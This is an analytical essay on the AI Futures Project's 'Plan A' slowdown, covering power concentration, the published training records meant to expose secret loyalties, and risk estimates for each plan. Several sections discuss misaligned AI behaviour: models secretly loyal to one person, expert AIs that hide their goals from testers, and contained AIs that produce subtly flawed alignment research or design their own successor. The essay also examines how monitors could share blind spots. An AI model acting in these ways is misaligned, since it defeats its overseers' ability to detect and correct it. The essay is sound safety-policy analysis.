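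A third party that could capture the regime appears around 2040, when governments give AI systems final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons. If one of those systems were secretly loyal to someone, that person could seize a country without persuading any generals. Even a system with no secret loyalty would have to make political judgements. If two candidates both claimed to have won a presidential election and accused each other of attempting a coup, an AI that controlled only the missiles could refuse both. An AI that also enforced the slowdown deal might have to recognise one candidate's orders, and doing nothing could help whoever already held the capital.

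The values chosen for these systems matter as much as their obedience. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs to then settle conflicts by bargaining with one another. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project stresses that nobody would force a single alignment plan on all companies, and that it wants a peaceful world with many centres of power. This variety should make it harder for one person to capture every system at once. But people could not easily follow bargains between AIs much smarter than themselves, and would have little chance of noticing if one came at their expense.

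In the discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project accepted that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this role may be very difficult, called this a big concern, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan relies on having years with roughly human-level AIs, during which many people could work on the problem.

### Why racing could be worse

Kokotajlo thinks the default path is much more dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a race in which one to three companies end up with AI that does nearly everyone's job and choose its values in secret. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anybody noticing. Later, the same few companies would control armies of robots. Governments would also have less reason to care about citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

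Alexander expects the winner's government to step in eventually. It might gradually merge with the company, as in *AI 2027*, or seize it, or lose a struggle against it. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases.

Anyone can buy a subscription to a good model today, but this gives customers limited protection. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that the company decides what the model will refuse to do and can change its behaviour overnight. A government could secretly order such a change in the name of national security. The plan also says that xAI and Google appear to have already put hidden agendas into their models, in cases blatant enough for people to notice.

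In this argument, the alternative to Plan A is a fast race that ends in a runaway winner. If AI improves more slowly, or if several companies stay level without a deal, as they roughly have so far, ordinary competition would partly keep power from concentrating, and the case for accepting new government powers would be weaker.

### How published research would spread power

Plan A's authors claim that slowing down and publishing research would together keep any one group from dominating. The mechanism works in steps:

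1. The capability ceiling stops the leading company from pulling away in an intelligence explosion.
2. Companies publish their algorithms, so a newcomer with enough money and chips can build a model nearly as good.
3. Companies in several countries reach the ceiling and sell similar models. The authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.
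4. Customers can easily switch, so a company that cheats or manipulates them loses business. People whose own government uses AI for propaganda can consult a foreign model.

Kokotajlo compares the result to the food market, where many similar products compete and each carries an ingredient label. Published training records would serve the same purpose as those labels.

The records would also make secret loyalties harder to hide. Suppose a company wants its model to favour the chief executive's political allies. It has to train the model with examples or rewards that teach the bias. Under Plan A this training leaves logs at the research data centre, where outsiders, including competitors with a commercial reason to look, can examine the code, test half-trained versions of the model, and compare their findings with the company's public account of the model's values.

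Governments would face the same scrutiny. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for its politics, judges and journalists could examine the model and decide who was right. Under the weaker arrangement, in which only official auditors see the research, American companies could all train the same political bias into their models. American auditors might be too busy to notice, or might share the bias, and Chinese auditors might not care.

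### Where it could fail

The weakest point is that a company could instill the loyalty through biased examples in the training data that Plan A keeps closed to prevent theft. Researchers could still test the finished model, but every test might miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis.

The AIs would also write too much for outsiders to read. The one-megabyte-per-second channel out of a research site could carry the written reasoning of 5,000 AIs as they worked, at roughly 200 bytes per second each. If a site ran a million AI researchers, outsiders could see at most half a per cent of what they wrote. The paper suggests asking an AI on the site to search the records and write a short report, but the report's readers would then have to trust that AI. Using AIs from several rival companies would make a cover-up harder.

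Publishing algorithms would not give countries the chips to run them, so a country without data centres would still have to buy its AI from abroad. Companies with a quarter of the leader's compute would match the leader only while the ceiling held. If the deal collapsed, the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb implies that the leader would advance about 2.6 times as fast as these companies.

Access to foreign models is less secure than the mechanism assumes. Astral Codex Ten notes that when the United States orders a foreign company to block American users, the company nearly always complies. Technically skilled people could get around the block, but most voters would not. A government that wanted to control what its citizens heard would only need to block the few frontier AI companies.

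The *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that publication would not stop a government from hiding loyalties if the United States and China colluded to keep secrets from the rest of the world. They would have a motive to collude, because they could check each other by showing the research only to each other's inspectors, while publishing it would reduce their shared advantage over everyone else. The deal would depend on their suspicion of each other, which years of successful cooperation might reduce.

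Planned Obsolescence agrees that full publication would make it much harder to plant secret loyalties in systems that governments and armies rely on. If the world settled for outside auditors instead, how widely power was spread would depend on who chose the auditors and whom they reported to.

Even before any deal, governments could reduce the danger of exclusive access. AI 2040's early policies include a limit on the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones they offer the public. The critic who rejects much of the plan supports this limit because it would keep the public from falling far behind insiders. A company could comply by using weaker models itself, but it could also comply by releasing a dangerous model sooner, so the limit would need to come with safety tests before release.

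## How much risk would remain if the slowdown succeeded?

Even if a slowdown lasted a decade and kept power spread out, somebody would still build superintelligence at the end of it, and that could go wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where one loaded chamber in six means a risk of about 17 per cent. He still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

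### What the estimates measure

One of Kokotajlo's co-authors, the one who would prefer five well-used years to ten with weak models, sounds much more hopeful. This co-author estimates the chance of a "great future" in three cases:

- 95 per cent for a well-run ten-year Plan A that follows the path in the scenario
- 50 per cent for a crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh limits on compute and no exception for safety research
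- 20 per cent for no slowdown, which is Plan D

Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if a government tried it from early 2029, whether it did so well or badly. Hamamoto reports Lifland's medians for avoiding a misaligned takeover and for reaching a great future. The middle column below is 100 minus the chances of a takeover and of a great future, so it is only approximate.

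| Plan | Misaligned takeover | No takeover, but no great future | Great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| B, sabotage of China | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C with domestic regulation | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| C, leading company spends its lead | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| D, race | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The middle column explains much of the apparent conflict. A future can fall short of great without being a catastrophe, for example if people keep control of AI but live under a dictator. Lifland thinks that under Plan A, such outcomes are about as likely as a takeover.

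The rest of the gap between 42 and 95 per cent arises because the 95 per cent applies only if governments follow the planned path for ten years, whereas Lifland's 42 per cent includes attempts that governments bungle or abandon.

Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is harder to interpret. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors give Plan A a 70 to 81 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, which leaves a risk of 19 to 30 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure is lower, perhaps because he counts only the worst takeovers. Some people think an AI that had taken over might leave humans the Earth, since doing so would mean giving up only a tiny share of the resources in space. If Kokotajlo's figure includes badly run attempts, it is consistent with the co-author's 95 per cent chance of a great future. If it assumes a well-run plan, the two estimates conflict, because the co-author's leaves at most 5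 per cent for catastrophe.

Greenblatt's October 2025 ranking of plans, which came before the scenario, gave lower numbers. It put the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, the plan with the least political will. That version of Plan A assumed strong international cooperation, which is probably part of the reason the numbers were lower.

MIRI's researchers mostly describe the danger without putting a number on it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that the default course has "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction". Besides loss of control, they list misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. A single figure for the risk under a successful halt would mean little anyway. During the halt, the risk would come mainly from covert projects, the halt collapsing and the models already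 in use. Building superintelligence after the halt would still be dangerous, and how dangerous would depend on what researchers had learned by then.

### Allowing for a deal that fails

The co-author's figures don't cover how likely governments are to stay on the planned path. Another member of the team estimates about a 50 per cent chance that a slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The calculation below combines the two estimates as an illustration, and none of the scenario's authors has proposed it.

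Suppose the deal has an even chance of holding, and a failed deal leaves the same odds as no slowdown. The chance of a great future is then:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575, or about 58 per cent

The second term is the doubtful one, because the dry tinder problem could make a failed deal worse than no deal. But some alignment research would survive the breakdown, and a deal that had only degraded might still slow AI development a little.

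| Chance of a great future after the deal fails | What it assumes | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The later race always ends badly | 48% |
| 10% | Extra chips halve the odds of a good outcome | 53% |
| 20% | Same odds as no slowdown | 58% |
| 35% | Some of the safety work survives | 65% |
| 50% | The deal decays into a crude slowdown | 73% |

Even the figure in the first row is more than twice the 20 per cent the co-author gives for no slowdown. If a failed deal always led to disaster, the deal would still be better than racing as long as it had at least a 21 per cent chance of holding, because 0.21 × 0.95 is about 0.20. This threshold depends heavily on the 95 per cent chance that a deal that holds ends well. If that chance were 50 per cent, the deal would need a 40 per cent chance of holding.

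A covert project could also spoil the deal, and the co-author puts that risk at around 20 per cent. The co-author values a deal that breaks down at about 1.3 times one that a covert project overtakes. If the first is worth 20 per cent, the second is worth about 15. Treating the two failures as separate leaves a 30 per cent chance that neither happens:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.42

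This equals Lifland's median. The match is partly luck, because some covert projects would appear in deals that would have broken down anyway, and any such overlap would raise the total. Still, it suggests that the two authors differ less about Plan A than the figures of 95 and 42 per cent imply.

### Containment first, trust later

Under Plan A, nobody needs to trust the first expert-level AIs. In the 80,000 Hours summary, the alignment work has four stages:

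1. Build strong controls, with independently trained AIs watching one another and hostile teams testing the defences.
2. Use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model) to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation.
3. Set huge numbers of those AIs to work on alignment, possibly thinking much faster than people.
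4. Use their work to build systems that researchers can understand thoroughly or prove safe.

The scenario spreads these stages over the 2030s. According to Hamamoto, arguments that rely on containment alone begin to reach their limits after the pause in 2035. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and regulators loosen the rules in 2040.

The method requires that the weakest AI that could take over most alignment research be less capable than the strongest AI that people can still contain. A rough draft alignment plan by some of the scenario's authors, written for a company with only a few months' lead, would by default pause at the lower of these two levels. Plan A's pause at top-expert level works only if that level falls between them.

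The main technical disagreement about Plan A is probably whether the window exists. The MIRI team doubts it does. Nobody has built an AI that can do most alignment research, so nobody can yet measure either edge of the window. Plan A at least approaches it slowly, and governments could stop early if containment tests went badly, provided they believed the results.

### AIs that hide their goals

Kokotajlo's warning about hidden goals applies most strongly to expert-level AIs, which would know what their testers want to see.

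Plan A's first defence is to limit the harm an AI could do, whatever its intentions. Besides the monitoring described earlier, Astral Codex Ten describes guards who search people for storage devices as they leave the data centre. Researchers would also test how well the models built to misbehave could hack or manipulate people, and would keep security ahead of those abilities.

The second defence is to give a misaligned AI something to gain by cooperating. The scenario includes payment for AIs' work, a right to refuse unpleasant tasks, and a promise to preserve old models' weights. Alexander adds that if an AI escaped, or came close, people would prepare to bargain with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. These measures might persuade an AI with modest aims to reveal itself, but they would do less to persuade one that expected to gain far more by waiting.

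The scenario doesn't assume that the expert AIs are loyal. One critic points to a concession in a footnote that AIs of that period would steer the world in a different direction if they could. Containment therefore has to hold for several years against a large population of these AIs.

Using AIs from different companies as guards helps most when they fail independently. If five AIs watch an action, each has a 10 per cent chance of missing something dangerous, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that all five share a blind spot, they will miss it about once in 100 cases, a thousand times as often. Plan A makes shared blind spots more likely in one respect, because companies that publish their training methods will tend to copy one another. Governments could counter this by paying some developers to use different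 methods, even if the resulting models were weaker.

### Alignment research that only looks right

Contained AIs could also do bad research. A misaligned AI might produce a convincing alignment method with a flaw that served its own ends, and an honest AI might make a mistake. A flaw in a method for aligning superintelligent AI might not show up until somebody had built such an AI, whereas a flaw in a cancer drug would show up in trials.

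Plan A relies on an enormous amount of checking. According to Hamamoto, in Lifland's comparison safety work would get 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of compute under Plan A and 500,000 in a race. It would also get a million researcher-years instead of 200. Because the research is published, outsiders could check it too.

Humans are the bottleneck in this checking. The million researcher-years seem to count people, since 200 is a plausible size for the safety staff in a one-year race. Alexander expects tens of billions of AI researcher-years, so each human year would have to cover at least 10,000 AI years. People could not read even a summary of most of the work, so they would have to rely on AIs to check other AIs, and the shared blind spots would matter again.

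The draft alignment plan similarly argues that beyond a certain level, smarter contained AIs would not speed up safety research, because people would have to hold the work back until they understood it. The best remedy is to favour results that are easier to check than to produce. Mathematical proofs are an example, which is one reason Alexander hopes for AI designs that allow them. But a proof that an AI is aligned would only cover the definition of "aligned" it started from, and people would still have to decide whether that definition matched what they wanted.

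### Regulators who approve unsafe models

The third danger comes from officials. In the scenario, governments raise the capability ceiling repeatedly between 2030 and 2035, and each time a regulator has to accept a safety case. In one imagined failure, a leader decides it is time to go past the ceiling and dares other countries to stop him.

Several small risks add up to a large one. If governments raise the ceiling ten times and each decision has a 2 per cent chance of being a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one is:

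1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent

Even if nothing else could go wrong, each decision would need a risk below about 1.6 per cent to keep the total below Kokotajlo's 15 per cent. No AI regulator has a track record that demonstrates such accuracy. Aviation regulators do, but they built theirs by investigating crashes that did not endanger the rest of the world.

Plan A's defence is to publish its research, so that outsiders can object to flaws and governments can hold the ceiling where it is while people debate the objections. This should catch honest mistakes fairly well. It would work less well if every government wanted the next step, because each would be relying on the others to object. Fewer, larger steps would mean fewer decisions but make each one riskier, so a government worried about this danger would do better to lengthen the time between steps.

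### Handing over too early

Governments can correct most mistakes in the first decade by retraining a model or switching off a data centre. The handover around 2040 removes that option. In Hamamoto's account, people pass more and more institutions and equipment to AIs, until they can no longer shut everything down even if they want to.

An AI does not have to be perfect to be safe to hand over to. The question in the draft alignment plan is whether the first trusted AIs would make successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than themselves. If each generation corrected half of the flaws it inherited, less than 0.1 per cent would remain after ten generations. If each generation instead made the flaws 10 per cent worse, they would be 2.6 times as large by then. A small difference in the first trusted AIs could therefore decide the outcome, and researchers would have to detect it before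 the handover.

Plan A's safeguards here are the two tests described earlier, one before the handover and a stricter one before superintelligence, and a pause with no fixed end. Leaders would still feel pressure to hurry, because each additional year carries some chance that the deal collapses and because the AIs might argue convincingly that they were ready. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique the plan, would prefer a slower handover than the one in its story. Plan A apparently favors a slower one too, and describes its success story as working "only in the nick of time". Governments could reduce the danger by handing over functions one at a time, beginning with those they could take back. That would not help with nuclear weapons, because it might be impossible to recover from even one mistake.

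### The view that a regulated climb is still fatal

One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion puts the chance of extinction, or of losing real control over the future, at 98 per cent if the major laboratories keep advancing roughly as they do now. The commenter thinks that letting the public and governments watch this research and object to it would hardly lower the risk, and would prefer to stop training new models and shrink the supply of chips, leaving alignment to researchers who barely need them. If 98 per cent is right for Plan A and a race would be slightly worse, the deal lowers the risk by only a point or two, and the effort should go into Plan S.

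Another critic argues that superintelligence would arrive within a few years of the deal, and that millions of AIs at the level of the greatest human scientists would not stay inside any political order, however closely people watched them. One of the authors asked who would build the superintelligence, given that inspectors would see all legal research and a covert project would have little compute. That is a good answer about rogue companies and governments, but it does not address the critic's main worry that the contained AIs would build superintelligence themselves.

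A defender of Plan A could reply that an AI with good ideas still needs chips to train a successor, and all the chips would be under guard. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned system overcomes this obstacle by winning its company's trust and designing the company's next model. Under Plan A, other companies and governments would have to understand the design before anyone could use it. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can tell a sound design from one meant to deceive them, and a critic who thinks they can't has good reason to reject Plan A.

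### The view that the baseline risk is too low

The opposite objection is that the race was never very dangerous. Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to start. Lee sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near omnipotence and people who, like him, don't. Someone who shares his view would expect slow experiments, laws and rivals to constrain an AI in a data centre, as they constrain everyone else.

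Forecasters' estimates vary widely. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a figure of 10 per cent, but Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out that the survey sets no date, so nobody can convert that figure into a yearly risk.

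Lifland estimates that Plan A would cut the risk of takeover from 75 to 28 per cent, a reduction of about 63 per cent. The table applies the same proportional cut to the lower starting points. The figures cover somewhat different disasters, so the table gives only a sense of scale.

| Source of the starting risk | Risk without a deal | Risk after a 63% cut | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
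| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.24 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 1.1% | 1.9 |
| AI researchers | 10% | 3.7% | 6.3 |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 47 |

People in the first two rows have little reason to accept a plan that strengthens China, gives officials new powers and builds vast data centres that would be destroyed in a crisis. Those drawbacks could easily outweigh a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. For people in the last row, the drawbacks would have to be enormous to matter.

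Even if the low estimates are right, the danger is not negligible. Globaia calculates that the superforecasters' estimate, expressed as an annual risk, is within a factor of two of the limit set for the failure of a single dam, and that the experts' estimate is four times the limit. A dam failure also kills people in only one valley, while an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. This is a strong argument for spending more on AI safety and for cheap precautions such as chip tracking, but it does not by itself justify Plan A.

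### How much evidence stands behind the numbers

All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past cases to estimate a failure rate from. Nobody has run an international AI slowdown, contained an expert-level AI for years or handed a government's powers to a machine. Lifland calls his figures "rough best guesses" and says the recommendation of Plan A does not depend on the specifics.

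People who worked on the same scenario and had read one another's arguments still disagree about the risk, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. For Plan C, in which the leading company uses up part of its lead, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at about 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at 50, Halstead at a third and Greenblatt at about 20. For a race, Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at 90 per cent and Greenblatt at 45.

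They agree much more closely about Plan A, where their estimates span only 11 points. This is weak evidence that the estimates are right, since they designed the plan together and share its assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and how much good work contained AIs will do. An independent team starting from MIRI's assumptions, or from Lee's, would probably give very different figures.

The ranking of the plans is more reliable than the percentages because it depends on only two assumptions. The first is that more time and more checking make alignment more likely to succeed, and the second is that a failed deal is not much worse than a race. Neither is certain, as the dry tinder problem shows, but researchers can study both without guessing the chance of extinction. They can already test containment, for instance by measuring how often one AI catches another that developers have trained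 to deceive. A low catch rate would be a good reason to set the first capability ceiling well below expert level, though a high one would not prove that the method works on expert-level AIs.
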